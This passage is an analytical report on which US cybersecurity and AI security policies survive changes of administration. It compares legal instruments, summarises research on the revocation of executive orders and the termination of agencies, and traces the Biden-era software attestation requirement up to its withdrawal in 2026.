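# Which Technology Security Policies Survive a Change of Government, and Why

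## What it means for a policy to survive a change of government

A new government inherits its predecessor's laws, regulations, orders and promises, and it can end some of them far more easily than others. American policy on technology security (mostly cybersecurity, and since about 2023 also the safety of advanced AI) provides good evidence of this, because since the early 2010s administrations of both parties have made such policy in nearly every legal form available to them, and the White House has changed parties three times.

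On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump cancelled 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda with one signature. The list, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), included Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, Biden's main order on AI, but not Executive Order 14144, a long cybersecurity order that Biden had signed four days earlier. Lack of time does not explain the omission, because the list included a minor order signed the same day as the cybersecurity order, on hiring former AmeriCorps volunteers as civil servants. Trump could have cancelled the cybersecurity order as easily as the AI order, since both were executive orders.

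### Why "still on the books" is a poor test

The law and policy site Just Security acknowledged in *Biden's Cybersecurity Executive Order and What Comes Next Under Trump* that Trump might already have withdrawn the order by the time people read the article. In June 2025 he amended it instead. The Congressional Research Service describes the changes in *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025). Software vendors no longer had to attest to the government that they develop their products securely, and agencies no longer had to work on digital identity. Many of the order's other projects had never started, or the new administration had not taken them up. The order still counts as a survivor if survival means only remaining in force.

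The same count can also err in the other direction. Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies did under it, so in his January order Trump told two of his advisers to review all the actions that had followed from the 78 and to rescind, replace or amend them as needed. A president can also revoke an order and later sign one on the same subject. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on AI cybersecurity and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), as Edwards (2026) reported in *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*.

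So the question has to be about effects. Durability, as the word is used from here on, means whether a policy still has its intended effect after power passes to a government that did not make it. Seven labels describe the possible outcomes:

- Kept: the new government leaves the policy working much as before. In 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions on people behind serious cyberattacks, and presidents of both parties have since amended that order without ending it.
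- Renamed: the work goes on under another name, sometimes with another emphasis. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Narrowed: part of the policy goes and the rest still works. The January 2025 cybersecurity order is the example above.
- Hollowed out: the policy remains valid on paper but lacks the staff, money or enforcement it needs. Congress can bring this about by forbidding an agency to spend money on enforcing one of its own rules.
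- Lapsed: an expiry date passes and nobody renews the policy. This happened on 30 September 2025 to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share data on threats; Congress revived it some weeks later for a limited time.
- Revoked: someone with the power to end the policy does so, as Trump did with the AI order.
- Never enacted: the policy remained a proposal. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress for a law making software companies liable for insecure products, and Congress did not pass one.

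A policy can pass through several of these categories in turn, and deciding which one applies takes judgement. For example, in the White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), Trump changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in two places in the 2015 sanctions order. The edit narrowed the wording but probably changed nothing in practice, because the Congressional Research Service could not find any case in which the government had used the order against a domestic person. "Kept" is therefore a better label than "narrowed".

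### The governments and the agencies

Obama, a Democrat, held office from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017. Trump, a Republican, followed until 20 January 2021, then Biden, a Democrat, until 20 January 2025, when Trump returned to office. Each of these handovers also changed the party in power, so the American record since 2009 cannot show how a policy fares when a new president of the same party takes over.

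This report refers often to five bodies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards that it cannot enforce but that other bodies make binding. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the president's budget office. It also tells agencies how to run their programmes and reviews their important regulations before they are published. The National Cyber Director heads a White House office, which Congress established in 2021, that coordinates cyber policy across the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an independent commission, regulates the securities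 markets and decides what listed companies must tell investors, including about cyberattacks.

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June order on encryption that quantum computers cannot break, gives an idea of how the first four divide the work. In it, Trump put OMB and the National Cyber Director in charge of the overall move to the new encryption. He assigned NIST to provide technical guidance and CISA to help infrastructure operators plan.

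### Eight instruments, from hardest to easiest to undo

The legal form of a policy determines who can end it and how much work that takes.

| Instrument | Who can end it | Procedure | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president together; a court | A new law; a ruling that the statute is unconstitutional | Years, if ever |
| Final rule | The agency; Congress; a court | Public notice, comments and a new final rule; a resolution against a recent rule; a lawsuit | Often a year or more for the agency, weeks or months for Congress |
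| Agency directive under a statute | The agency | A notice of cancellation or a new directive | Days |
| Executive order | Any president; Congress or a court in some cases | A new order | The same day |
| OMB memorandum | OMB | A new memorandum | The same day |
| Classified presidential memorandum | Any president | A new memorandum, possibly secret | The same day |
| Strategy document | Any administration | A new strategy, or neglect | At once |
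| Voluntary agreement | Any party to it | Ceasing to comply | At once |

The largest difference in this table is between the second and third rows. Ending a policy in the first two rows requires an open procedure that opponents can join, delay or challenge in court. From the third row down, one official can usually end a policy alone, and the rows differ mostly in how senior that official must be and how many people will notice.

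Repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. In the Senate, a determined minority can usually force supporters of repeal to find 60 of the 100 votes. As Richards (2021) explained in *Executive Orders*, Congress can also write an executive order into law, after which a later president can no longer simply revoke it.

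#### Final rules

A final rule is a binding regulation, and it is hard to undo because repealing it takes the same steps as adopting it. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 defines rulemaking as formulating, amending or repealing a rule. In each case the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and publishes the result with its reasons. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a new rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is a "major" rule with large economic effects. Anyone harmed by the repeal can then sue.

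None of this protects a rule that is still a draft. Every recent president who took over from the other party has frozen unfinished regulations in his first days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), though the freezes have spared rules that a statute requires and rules of independent commissions such as the SEC. An agency that is a week from finishing a rule on inauguration day may therefore lose years of work.

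The procedure has exceptions, and agencies have used them heavily in recent years. An agency may skip notice and comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and also for military or foreign affairs functions. Of the 1,177 major rules GAO counted between January 2013 and January 2025, agencies issued 128 as interim or direct final rules without a prior proposal, many of them during the pandemic. The second Trump administration has used the exceptions for a different purpose. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how, in July 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postponed deadlines for cutting methane emissions through an interim rule that took effect immediately. Environmental groups sued. In December the agency replaced the interim rule with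 a final one, and the court dismissed the suit against the interim rule as moot without deciding whether skipping notice and comment had been lawful.

Courts have pushed back where they reached the question. In 2026 a federal district court threw out parts of an interim rule on immigration appeals because the government had stretched the exceptions to notice and comment too far, and the government has appealed. The administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a rule nationwide at all, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. Judges can use that power against a rule or against its repeal, so it can make a policy less durable or more durable. For now, notice and comment makes an outright repeal slow. It does much less to prevent delay, and a rule whose deadlines keep being postponed may have little effect.

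#### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can cancel a recent final rule faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, by passing a joint resolution with simple majorities in both houses and getting the president's signature. In the Senate, 30 members can force the resolution out of committee, debate is limited to ten hours, and senators cannot filibuster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*, members must introduce the resolution within 60 days of continuous session, and the Senate must act within 60 Senate session days to use these expedited procedures.

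The "lookback" clause matters most when the government changes. If Congress adjourns for the year before the periods for reviewing a rule have run out, they restart in the next session. Rules from the last months of an outgoing administration therefore come before the new Congress and president. The same rules would have been much safer if the agency had finished them a year earlier.

Cancellation under the act is also harsher than an ordinary repeal. The law treats the rule as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it. A few agencies have later issued rules that critics thought too similar, but each time the agency argued that the differences were real.

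By October 2026 Congress had cancelled 43 rules this way: one in 2001–2002, 16 in 2017–2018, three in 2021–2022 and 23 in 2025–2026. Each of those Congresses began in a year when the presidency changed parties, as one would expect, because presidents seldom agree to cancel their own agencies' rules. But the Congress that began in 2009, when Obama succeeded Bush, also followed a change of party and cancelled none.

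The act covers formal rules and some guidance documents, but not the president's own actions. Its limits are in dispute. In September 2026 a federal judge rejected the EPA's attempt to make Clean Air Act waivers it had given California subject to cancellation this way, according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves*.

#### Directives, orders and memoranda

An agency directive is an instruction that a statute empowers an agency to give, such as CISA's instructions to other federal agencies to fix a flaw in their software. Cancelling one takes hardly more effort than cancelling an executive order, but a directive ranks higher because the power to issue it comes from a statute. If a hostile director withdraws every directive, the next director can reissue them without going to Congress.

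By contrast, a later president can undo an executive order unless Congress has written its content into law. A revoking order takes effect when the president signs it, even if it appears in the official gazette days later. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009, each within weeks of taking office. Many orders nevertheless survive because nobody in the new White House wants them gone enough to put them on a list for revocation.

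OMB memoranda lack even the president's signature, and the office can withdraw one at any time. Withdrawing a memorandum can also end a court case over it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a judge's block on the administration's pause in grants and loans because OMB had rescinded the memorandum ordering the pause, as Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*.

Presidents also make security policy through national security memoranda, some of them classified. As Richards noted, executive orders and proclamations must be published, but a president may avoid this requirement by calling a directive something else. A memorandum ranks below an order because a president can change a secret one without the press, the industry or most of Congress knowing there is a policy to defend, though legally it is no easier to revoke. In his January 2025 order, Trump gave his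 national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

Outsiders often have to infer what became of a policy document from later references to it. For example, Trump's June 2026 encryption order takes a definition from Biden's 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure "or its successor". That is decent evidence that the memorandum was still in use, though the wording would also fit if it had been replaced.

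#### Strategies and voluntary agreements

A strategy document sets out what an administration intends to do but binds nobody. A new administration can replace or ignore it, so most of what it promises depends on whether someone has already turned it into an instrument higher up the table. Voluntary agreements, such as AI companies' promises to governments about testing their models, are weaker in one respect, because a company can abandon its promise while the president who obtained it is in office and still wants it kept.

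## How often laws and orders are undone: what the studies measure

A policy's legal form indicates how hard it is to end, but not how often anyone tries. Political scientists have counted that, and some of their results are the opposite of what the legal difficulty would suggest. Presidents have left most old executive orders alone, although they could cancel any of them in a day. More than half of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period, even though closing one often takes an act of Congress.

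### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an order is revoked in a given period if it has lasted until then. This let her test the effects of both an order's fixed traits and later political changes. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* reports that she found orders last longer when the president in office is politically close to the one who signed them, and when they rest on strong statutory authority. She also found that orders last longer if they were signed under divided government, when the other party held at least one house of Congress. Thrower's explanation is that a president facing a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which give a successor less to object to. This is only a tendency, since Trump revoked Biden's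 AI order on his first day back in office, even though Biden had signed it in October 2023, when Republicans held the House.

Two other political scientists later repeated her analysis on nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and 18 January 2021. They excluded ceremonial orders, such as those closing federal offices for a holiday, and found that about 74% of the rest had not been revoked by a later president. To isolate political reversals, they then looked only at the presidential term after the one in which the order was signed. The chance of revocation in that term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if one party held both the White House and Congress when the order was signed.

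They preferred the short period partly because mass revocations distort the long one. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and most of that was probably housekeeping. They also found that the results of survival models of these data depended on how they set up the models.

Most executive orders are minor, which lowers all of these rates, because a successor seldom has any reason to undo an order on how one agency should manage a stretch of land. The 74% figure therefore overstates the odds that a contested order will survive.

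### The 2025 revocations against the record

On his first day, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 67 of Biden's 162 numbered executive orders, or 41%. The historical average is 11% over the whole of the following term. Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), lists 78 items, but eleven are memoranda, which the studies above do not count. Biden's orders run from 13985 to 14146, with the starting number taken from Peters and Woolley's *Executive Orders* (2024), a count of orders by president.

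The 41% is too low for a fair comparison with the 11%, for two reasons. First, the 41% covers one day, whereas the 11% covers everything a successor does over a full term. Trump rescinded 19 more of Biden's actions in March 2025, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Second, the 11% leaves out ceremonial orders, while the 162 include them.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. The 11% is an average over successors of either party, and adding the full 4.5 points for a change of party would bring it to about 16%. Many of the 67 orders also mattered little by 2025. Six only settled who would run an agency if its head were unavailable, including one for the Office of the National Cyber Director. Biden had signed all six just 17 days earlier. Several more dealt with the Covid-19 emergency.

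Even so, 2025 was unusual beside earlier handovers between the parties:

| Incoming president | Predecessor's orders | Revoked | Share | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 364 | 25 | 7% | First year |
| Obama, 2009 | 291 | 9 | 3% | First year |
| Trump, 2017 | 276 | 11 | 4% | On taking office |
| Biden, 2021 | 220 | 72 | 33% | To January 2025, including some revocations by others |
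| Trump, 2025 | 162 | 67 | 41% | First day |

The periods differ too much for the rows to show a smooth trend. But a third of the orders from Trump's first term were undone within four years of its end, and two in five of Biden's were undone in a single day. For a controversial order that has to survive a change of party, a third is probably now a better starting estimate of the chance of being undone than 11%, though it rests on two handovers.

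An order's subject also affects whether it is revoked. Most of the 67 concerned diversity, climate, health or immigration. Biden's AI order was the only substantial technology security order on the list. The list did not include his main cybersecurity order, from May 2021, or his 2024 order restricting sales of Americans' bulk personal data to hostile countries.

### Effects that outlast the order

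Revoking an order does not always end its effects. The study that extended Thrower's data focuses on what it calls outcome immutability, the degree to which what a policy has already done cannot practically be undone. A president can revoke an order that opened public land to drilling, but cannot put back the oil already extracted. Likewise, a later president cannot make a declassified document secret again.

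The study classified each order by what its text did. An order counted as having hard-to-undo outcomes if it released people or property the government could not get back, moved or altered property, or set aside assets or staff for a purpose. Orders that only created a commission or asked for recommendations did not count, even if they might later lead to something irreversible. About 41% of all orders qualified. Later presidents revoked 21% of these and 30% of the others. In a model that also accounted for party control, war and other conditions, orders with hard-to-undo outcomes were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term. The 4.5-point effect of a change of party seemed to come mainly from the other orders, but the difference in this effect between the two groups was not statistically significant.

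In one of their cases, revoking an order had little effect. Since 1997 the Defense Department has given surplus equipment to local police. After the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, Obama ordered the recall of tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and some camouflage clothing. Police returned the equipment, and the department had most of it scrapped because the military had no use for it. When Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, the flow of equipment to police did not noticeably change, since little of the recalled kind was left to hand out.

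By contrast, Obama never managed to close the military prison at Guantanamo Bay, though on his second day in office he ordered it closed within a year. The Bush administration had collected little evidence that would stand up in court and had obtained some of its evidence by coercion, so trying the prisoners or moving them elsewhere was much harder than it would have been in 2002. Congress also resisted, but the legal problems would have existed anyway.

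The statistical part of this work has an obvious weakness because the researchers could not observe outcomes. They inferred them from the wording of the orders, and a computer classified 63% of the orders by matching phrases. The kind of order they were looking for, one that acts directly on government property or staff, has also become rarer. Such orders were a majority until the early 1950s, but since Reagan they have been only about one in five. Most technology security orders are probably not of this kind, because they tell agencies to write standards, plans and reports, which a new government can stop halfway. There are exceptions. For example, if an agency discloses a software flaw to the vendor and the vendor fixes it, a later order cannot undo the fix.

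### Policy feedback and a model of who gets a law

A policy can also last because it creates supporters who later defend it. This effect is called policy feedback, and it can also create opponents who attack the policy. In the drilling example, companies that invested in rigs will lobby against a reversal, while owners of beach houses may lobby for one. Immutability is different because it depends on what is physically or legally possible, not on who has power and what they want, so it would remain even if nobody lobbied.

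Foster uses policy feedback to explain why some presidential policies flip with every change of party while others persist. His example of a policy that flips is the Mexico City policy, which bars US funding for foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Since Reagan introduced it in the 1980s, Democratic presidents have cancelled it and Republican presidents have restored it. His example of a policy that persists is the Obama Justice Department's memos telling prosecutors not to spend resources enforcing federal drug law against state-legal cannabis markets. Attorney General Jeff Sessions, a well-known opponent of legalisation, withdrew the memos in January 2018, but two years later federal enforcement had still not evidently resumed. The memos had given a legal industry time to grow in the states, and it had won supporters in Congress.

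His formal model has two periods and two interest groups. Policy is a point on a line that starts at zero, and the left-leaning group wants to move it left, into negative numbers. A left-leaning president faces a more conservative Congress in the first period, and the right holds both branches in the second. Each group spends money to pull politicians towards its own position. The president can act alone, but only within a fixed distance of the starting point, whereas a law can move policy any distance.

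A group's resources depend on its initial strength, α, and on the previous policy's effect on the group, multiplied by a feedback term, β. When policy moves left, the left-leaning group gains resources and its rival loses them, and a larger β makes both changes larger.

In Foster's example, Congress's own preferred policy is 1, the first president's is −1, and the president can move policy by at most half a unit in either direction. The right-leaning group has a strength of 2 and the left-leaning group a strength of α. Once both groups have spent their money, Congress acts as if its preferred policy were 1 + 2 − α = 3 − α. It passes a law only if that point is left of −½, since otherwise it can leave the matter to the president. The left-leaning group therefore gets a law if α is above 3.5, and an executive order at −½ if α is between 1.5 and 3.5.

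After the government changes, the new president wants the same policy as Congress, and policy ends up at 3 − α − β. One example is a group with α = 2.5, which was too weak to get a law.

- Without any feedback (β = 0), policy moves to +½, which is worse for the group than before the order.
- If β is ½, policy returns to zero, as if nothing had happened.
- If β is 2, policy moves to −1½, well beyond what the order achieved.

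In general, the order survives if α + β is greater than 3.5. With these numbers, that is also the threshold for getting a law, so feedback has to make up the strength the group lacked at the outset. In the model a law always survives, because any group strong enough to get one is still strong enough to defend it.

Statutes may outlast orders partly because only causes with powerful backers become statutes. If so, a weakly supported policy might gain less from being put into law than the previous section's ranking of instruments suggests. Foster does not deny that repealing a law is harder in itself than revoking an order. He also acknowledges that Congress sometimes repeals laws, which his simplified model rules out. The main evidence for the feedback part of the model is the cannabis case, so the model is better at explaining how an order could outlast its opponents than at predicting which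 orders will.

### Laws and programmes

No government publication lists the laws that Congress has repealed, so Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) compiled their own list in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*. They searched historical newspapers, reference works and books of each period for the major repeals from 1877 to 2012, according to their account on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2015). Repeals rose sharply when the majority party was united and had just come to power after a long time in the minority.

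Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* adds a second test, from the book the two later wrote. They sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into repeals, amendments, reauthorisations, spending bills and bills on new subjects. Repeals were the least likely of the five to pass either chamber or to become law, even after allowing for other features of the bills. One-party control of the White House and Congress only weakly predicted whether a repeal succeeded, though most commentators treat it as the decisive condition. The Republican majority of 1995 is a typical example of the conditions that do matter. It was the party's first in both houses for more than 40 years, and it went on to end the national speed limit and the main federal welfare programme.

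Ragusa offers several reasons why repealing a law is harder than enacting one, although the formal procedure is the same. Sponsors of a new law can adjust its content and trade votes until enough members agree, while sponsors of a repeal can mostly offer only a return to the situation before the law. The party that passed the law defends it as part of its reputation. The people who benefit from the law usually know who they are and will fight to keep it, while the gains from repeal are spread thinly over everyone else. In 2024, for example, 18 House Republicans asked their own Speaker not to repeal Biden's clean energy tax credits "prematurely", because companies in their districts were receiving them. Every Republican had voted against those credits two years earlier.

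Repeal is most likely within ten years of a law's passage and becomes much rarer after that. This is only partly reassuring for a policy's backers. Ragusa notes that Congress can get much the same result by amending a law, cutting its funding or failing to renew it, and none of these counts as a repeal. A count of repeals would miss the 2015 information-sharing law, which lapsed shortly before it was ten years old, and any law weakened by amendments or funding cuts.

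Berry, Burden and Howell tried to measure the effects of laws more directly by tracking federal programmes instead. Their 2010 study covered about 2,000 programmes between 1971 and 2003 and found that a programme's chances of being ended or shrinking depended strongly on how the party balance in Congress had changed since its creation. This suggests that programmes are considerably less secure than the statutes behind them.

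### Agencies

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested the old belief that the longer an agency lives, the less likely it is to be terminated. They studied 398 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory commissions and bodies meant to be temporary. By the end of 1997 the government had terminated 227 of them, or 57%, and the median lifetime was 12 years.

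The risk of closure started low, rose to a peak as agencies aged, and then declined. The simplest estimate puts the peak at about five years, while the models put it between five and 12. The proposed explanation is that politicians rarely learn much about an agency in its first years, because news about it comes from occasional scandals and failures. Closing an agency is also expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have seen enough. An agency that gets through this period without a disaster tends to be left alone. CISA, at about eight years old, is now in the risky period.

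Politics affected the risk at least as much as age did. When one party held the White House and Congress, an agency's yearly risk was over 60% higher than under divided government. The risk rose by a similar amount when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. A complete switch from full control by one party to full control by the other roughly tripled it again. The study's example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology. Congress abolished it in 1995, soon after Republicans took control. Republican leaders said this would save money, though many members also resented the office's work on subjects such as health care.

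They also estimated that an agency Congress created by statute faced about a third of the yearly risk of one a president created by executive order. Foster's selection effect could explain some of that gap, since the agencies Congress creates may also have stronger supporters.

They also found, surprisingly, that agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, probably because closing one initially costs money for severance pay, moving its duties elsewhere and compensating those who object.

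Carpenter and Lewis counted only formal terminations, in which an agency's name, its functions, and its staff and organisation all had to change. They recognised that politicians can also effectively end an agency by cutting its budget, but left out such cases because they thought them rare and usually a step towards formal closure. By this definition, renaming the AI Safety Institute would not count as a termination, and neither would cutting half of an agency's staff while keeping its name.

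### What happens to policies that nearly failed

Every study so far compares only policies that were adopted. That makes it hard to say what passing a policy achieves, because policies that pass are likely to have been more popular or better funded than those that fail. A popular idea might have become law a few years later anyway.

One economist studied how long policies last by comparing American state referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, except that it becomes law. He collected more than 800 state policies since 1900 whose vote fell within 2.5 points of the threshold and traced whether each was in force over the following decades. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the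 narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Most of the losers in force by then had been adopted within the first few decades. The pattern was much the same for policies he judged important and those he judged minor, so trivial laws that nobody bothered to repeal don't explain it.

His explanation conflicts with the idea of policy feedback. He found no sign that voters came to like a policy once they had it, or that policies built their own support over time. Instead, interest in a subject is unusually high during a referendum, and afterwards too few people care enough to reopen the question, whichever way the vote went. Feedback may still matter in narrower fights, such as Foster's cannabis case, where an industry had money at stake and a handful of officials made the decision.

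The referendum results probably fit statutes better than presidential orders. Inattention seems less likely to protect an order, because the next president's staff arrive with a list of things to cancel. He found a similar pattern in a smaller sample of bills in Congress, but bills that failed there often passed later in a weaker form, so the gain from winning the first time was smaller. He also found that policies were less likely to last if their subject was likely to attract more interest after the vote, which may make laws on AI less durable.

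## Orders and proposals without a law behind them: software security and software liability

The Biden administration tried to hold software companies responsible for insecure products in two ways. It required companies that supplied software to the government to declare that they had developed it securely. It also asked Congress to make software companies liable when careless development harmed their users. Congress wrote neither policy into law, and by March 2026 the Trump administration had ended the declaration requirement and dropped the liability proposal.

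### A requirement built out of memoranda

In 2020 attackers broke into federal agencies and many companies by hiding malicious code in an update from the software maker SolarWinds. Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which told NIST to write guidance on secure development and told OMB to make agencies use only software whose makers attested, in a signed statement, that they followed it. The order did not regulate vendors directly.

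The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes what followed in *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*. NIST produced the Secure Software Development Framework, a catalogue of good practices for writing and maintaining software. In September 2022 OMB issued memorandum M-22-18, which told agencies to collect attestations from their suppliers. The memorandum covered firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services, according to the government contracts blog Inside Government Contracts. A second memorandum in 2023, M-23-16, clarified that the maker of a finished product had to sign, but the makers of its components did not. If a vendor could not sign, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product. In March 2024 OMB and CISA released a common form for the attestation.

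Vendors got a standard form to sign 34 months after the president's order, and the government-wide requirement lasted another 22 months.

According to SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, vendors only had to state on the form that they followed a selected subset of NIST's practices, without documents to prove it. But lying on the form was risky because the Justice Department was using the False Claims Act, a statute against defrauding the government, to sue contractors that knowingly misrepresented their security. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) describes this initiative. No president can revoke the False Claims Act, so it still applies to vendors that sign attestations for individual agencies.

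The obvious way to protect the requirement was to put it into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the binding rules for government purchasing, which officials generally amend through public notice and comment. Order 14028 had called for such contract language, and in 2023 officials opened a case to write it. The case was still open when OMB ended the requirement in January 2026.

Biden tried again four days before he left office, in Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that some vendors promised to follow security practices and then left well-known flaws unfixed. He gave OMB 30 days to recommend contract language, and gave the officials who write the FAR another 120 days to review it and start amending the rules. Vendors would have had to send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form,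 supporting evidence, and a list of their civilian agency customers. CISA would have checked a sample of the attestations against the evidence. The National Cyber Director would then have published the results, naming the vendor and the software version, and could have referred failed attestations to the Attorney General.

Biden also urged the FAR officials to consider a quicker interim rule. Even so, every deadline fell after the inauguration. On schedule, the 120 days would have run out around 15 June 2025, but Trump deleted the whole passage on 6 June.

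A final rule issued in 2023 would have been harder to remove, though the new administration might still have dropped it when it later overhauled the entire FAR.

### What Trump kept and cut in June 2025

Trump made these changes in Executive Order 14306, which edited Biden's order line by line. The Congressional Research Service summarised one of them as removing contractors' duty to attest, but it removed only the new process in Order 14144. The older requirement, under Order 14028 and OMB's two memoranda, remained in force for another seven months. The law firm Jenner & Block pointed this out in *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*, which goes through the changes item by item.

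| Subject | Kept | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendors | NIST guidance on secure development and patching; an update of NIST's framework | Attestations with evidence, CISA's checks, publication of the results; OMB's task of making the updated framework binding |
| Agencies' own networks | CISA's hunting for intruders; encryption of web address lookups and of some email traffic | Trials of logins that resist phishing; encryption between email servers |
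| Other suppliers | Contract terms for internet providers and space systems; a security label for consumer devices | Minimum security practices for federal contractors |
| Encryption that quantum computers cannot break | A CISA list of product types that offer it | Duties to buy and adopt it; outreach to foreign governments |
| AI in cyber defence | Wider access to research data; tracking of flaws in AI software | An energy sector pilot, a Defense Department programme and research priorities |
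| Digital identity documents | Nothing | Everything |

The first row shows how a standard can outlast the duty to follow it. Trump kept the requirement that NIST update the framework and set a new December 2025 deadline for a first version. He removed only the next step, in which OMB would have added the updated practices to its requirements for vendors.

Trump kept several planned duties on suppliers and dropped several items that cost vendors nothing, so his changes do not simply cut the burdens on companies and keep the work that agencies do for themselves. Under the White House text, for example, vendors of internet-connected consumer products must carry the US Cyber Trust Mark, a security label, to sell to the government from January 2027. He also left in place Biden's plan for contract terms that make internet providers secure the routing of traffic. The items he dropped include new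 NIST guidance on internet routing.

A White House fact sheet issued with the order explained the cuts by accusing Biden of micromanaging technical decisions that agencies could make better themselves. Jenner & Block thought this might account for some of the cuts, and that agencies might still be free to do what Trump no longer ordered. But Trump kept instructions as detailed as any he removed, such as the requirement that agencies support version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, by 2 January 2030.

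A better clue is what each duty on suppliers covered. Most of those that Trump kept concern the product or service the government is buying, and a buyer can check them fairly easily, for example by seeing whether a device carries the label. By contrast, the attestation scheme and the minimum practices concerned how a company runs its development or its security as a whole. The attestation scheme also gave the government the job of inspecting companies and publishing their failures. One exception to this pattern is Biden's instruction that agencies ask for quantum-safe encryption when buying certain products, which Trump cut even though it concerned a product feature. But a year later he signed an order to speed up the move to such encryption, so he probably had no objection to the aim.

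A firm legal basis does not explain the split either. Trump barely changed the part of the order on CISA's statutory power to hunt for intruders on other agencies' networks. But he also left alone the passages on encrypted web lookups, for which Biden had cited no particular statute.

All of this covers only the wording of the orders. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration's 2026 budget plans mostly cut agencies' cybersecurity funding, so some of the instructions in the "kept" column may never be carried out.

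### The end of the attestation requirement

On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew M-22-18 and M-23-16 in a two-page memorandum, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Director Russell Vought wrote that the earlier policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security, had kept agencies from working out requirements suited to their own needs, and had ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

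Agencies must still keep a full inventory of their software and hardware, and each must set its own policy for judging whether products are secure. They may keep using the common form, and they may write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product.

SAFECode disputed the word "burdensome". It argued that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and its main objection to the attestation had been that it covered too few of NIST's practices. A single form also let a vendor sign once for the whole government, and agencies did not need scarce experts to invent their own requirements. If each agency now writes its own form, vendors will spend time on paperwork that they could have spent on their software. An expert quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Experts Weigh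 in on the 2026 Cyber Strategy* called OMB's decision "deeply concerning" at a time when attackers increasingly target software flaws.

OMB gave no figures for the cost. SAFECode speaks mainly for companies that take secure development seriously, so its members probably found the form easier than a small vendor would. OMB's charge that the attestations were "unproven" is fairer than its charge about cost. Biden himself had complained in Order 14144 that vendors made security commitments but left known flaws open, which is why he wanted evidence and spot checks. OMB could have responded by checking the attestations, but it dropped them instead.

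The requirement had some of the supporters that policy feedback would predict, since companies that had already adapted had a reason to prefer one federal form to a dozen. But their interest was mild, and SAFECode published its defence after OMB had acted, when it considered the decision final. Inside Government Contracts described the decision as one of the few cybersecurity issues on which the two administrations diverged.

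On the scale used here, the government-wide requirement was revoked. Order 14028 is harder to classify. Trump did not revoke it in June 2025, and OMB did not mention it in M-26-05, so its instruction to require attestations remained after the memoranda that carried it out were rescinded. That part of the order counts as hollowed out. The change may be gradual for vendors. Davis Wright Tremaine advised them to expect agencies to keep asking for the common form or variations of it, and some agencies were already using modified versions before the change.

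### The liability proposal

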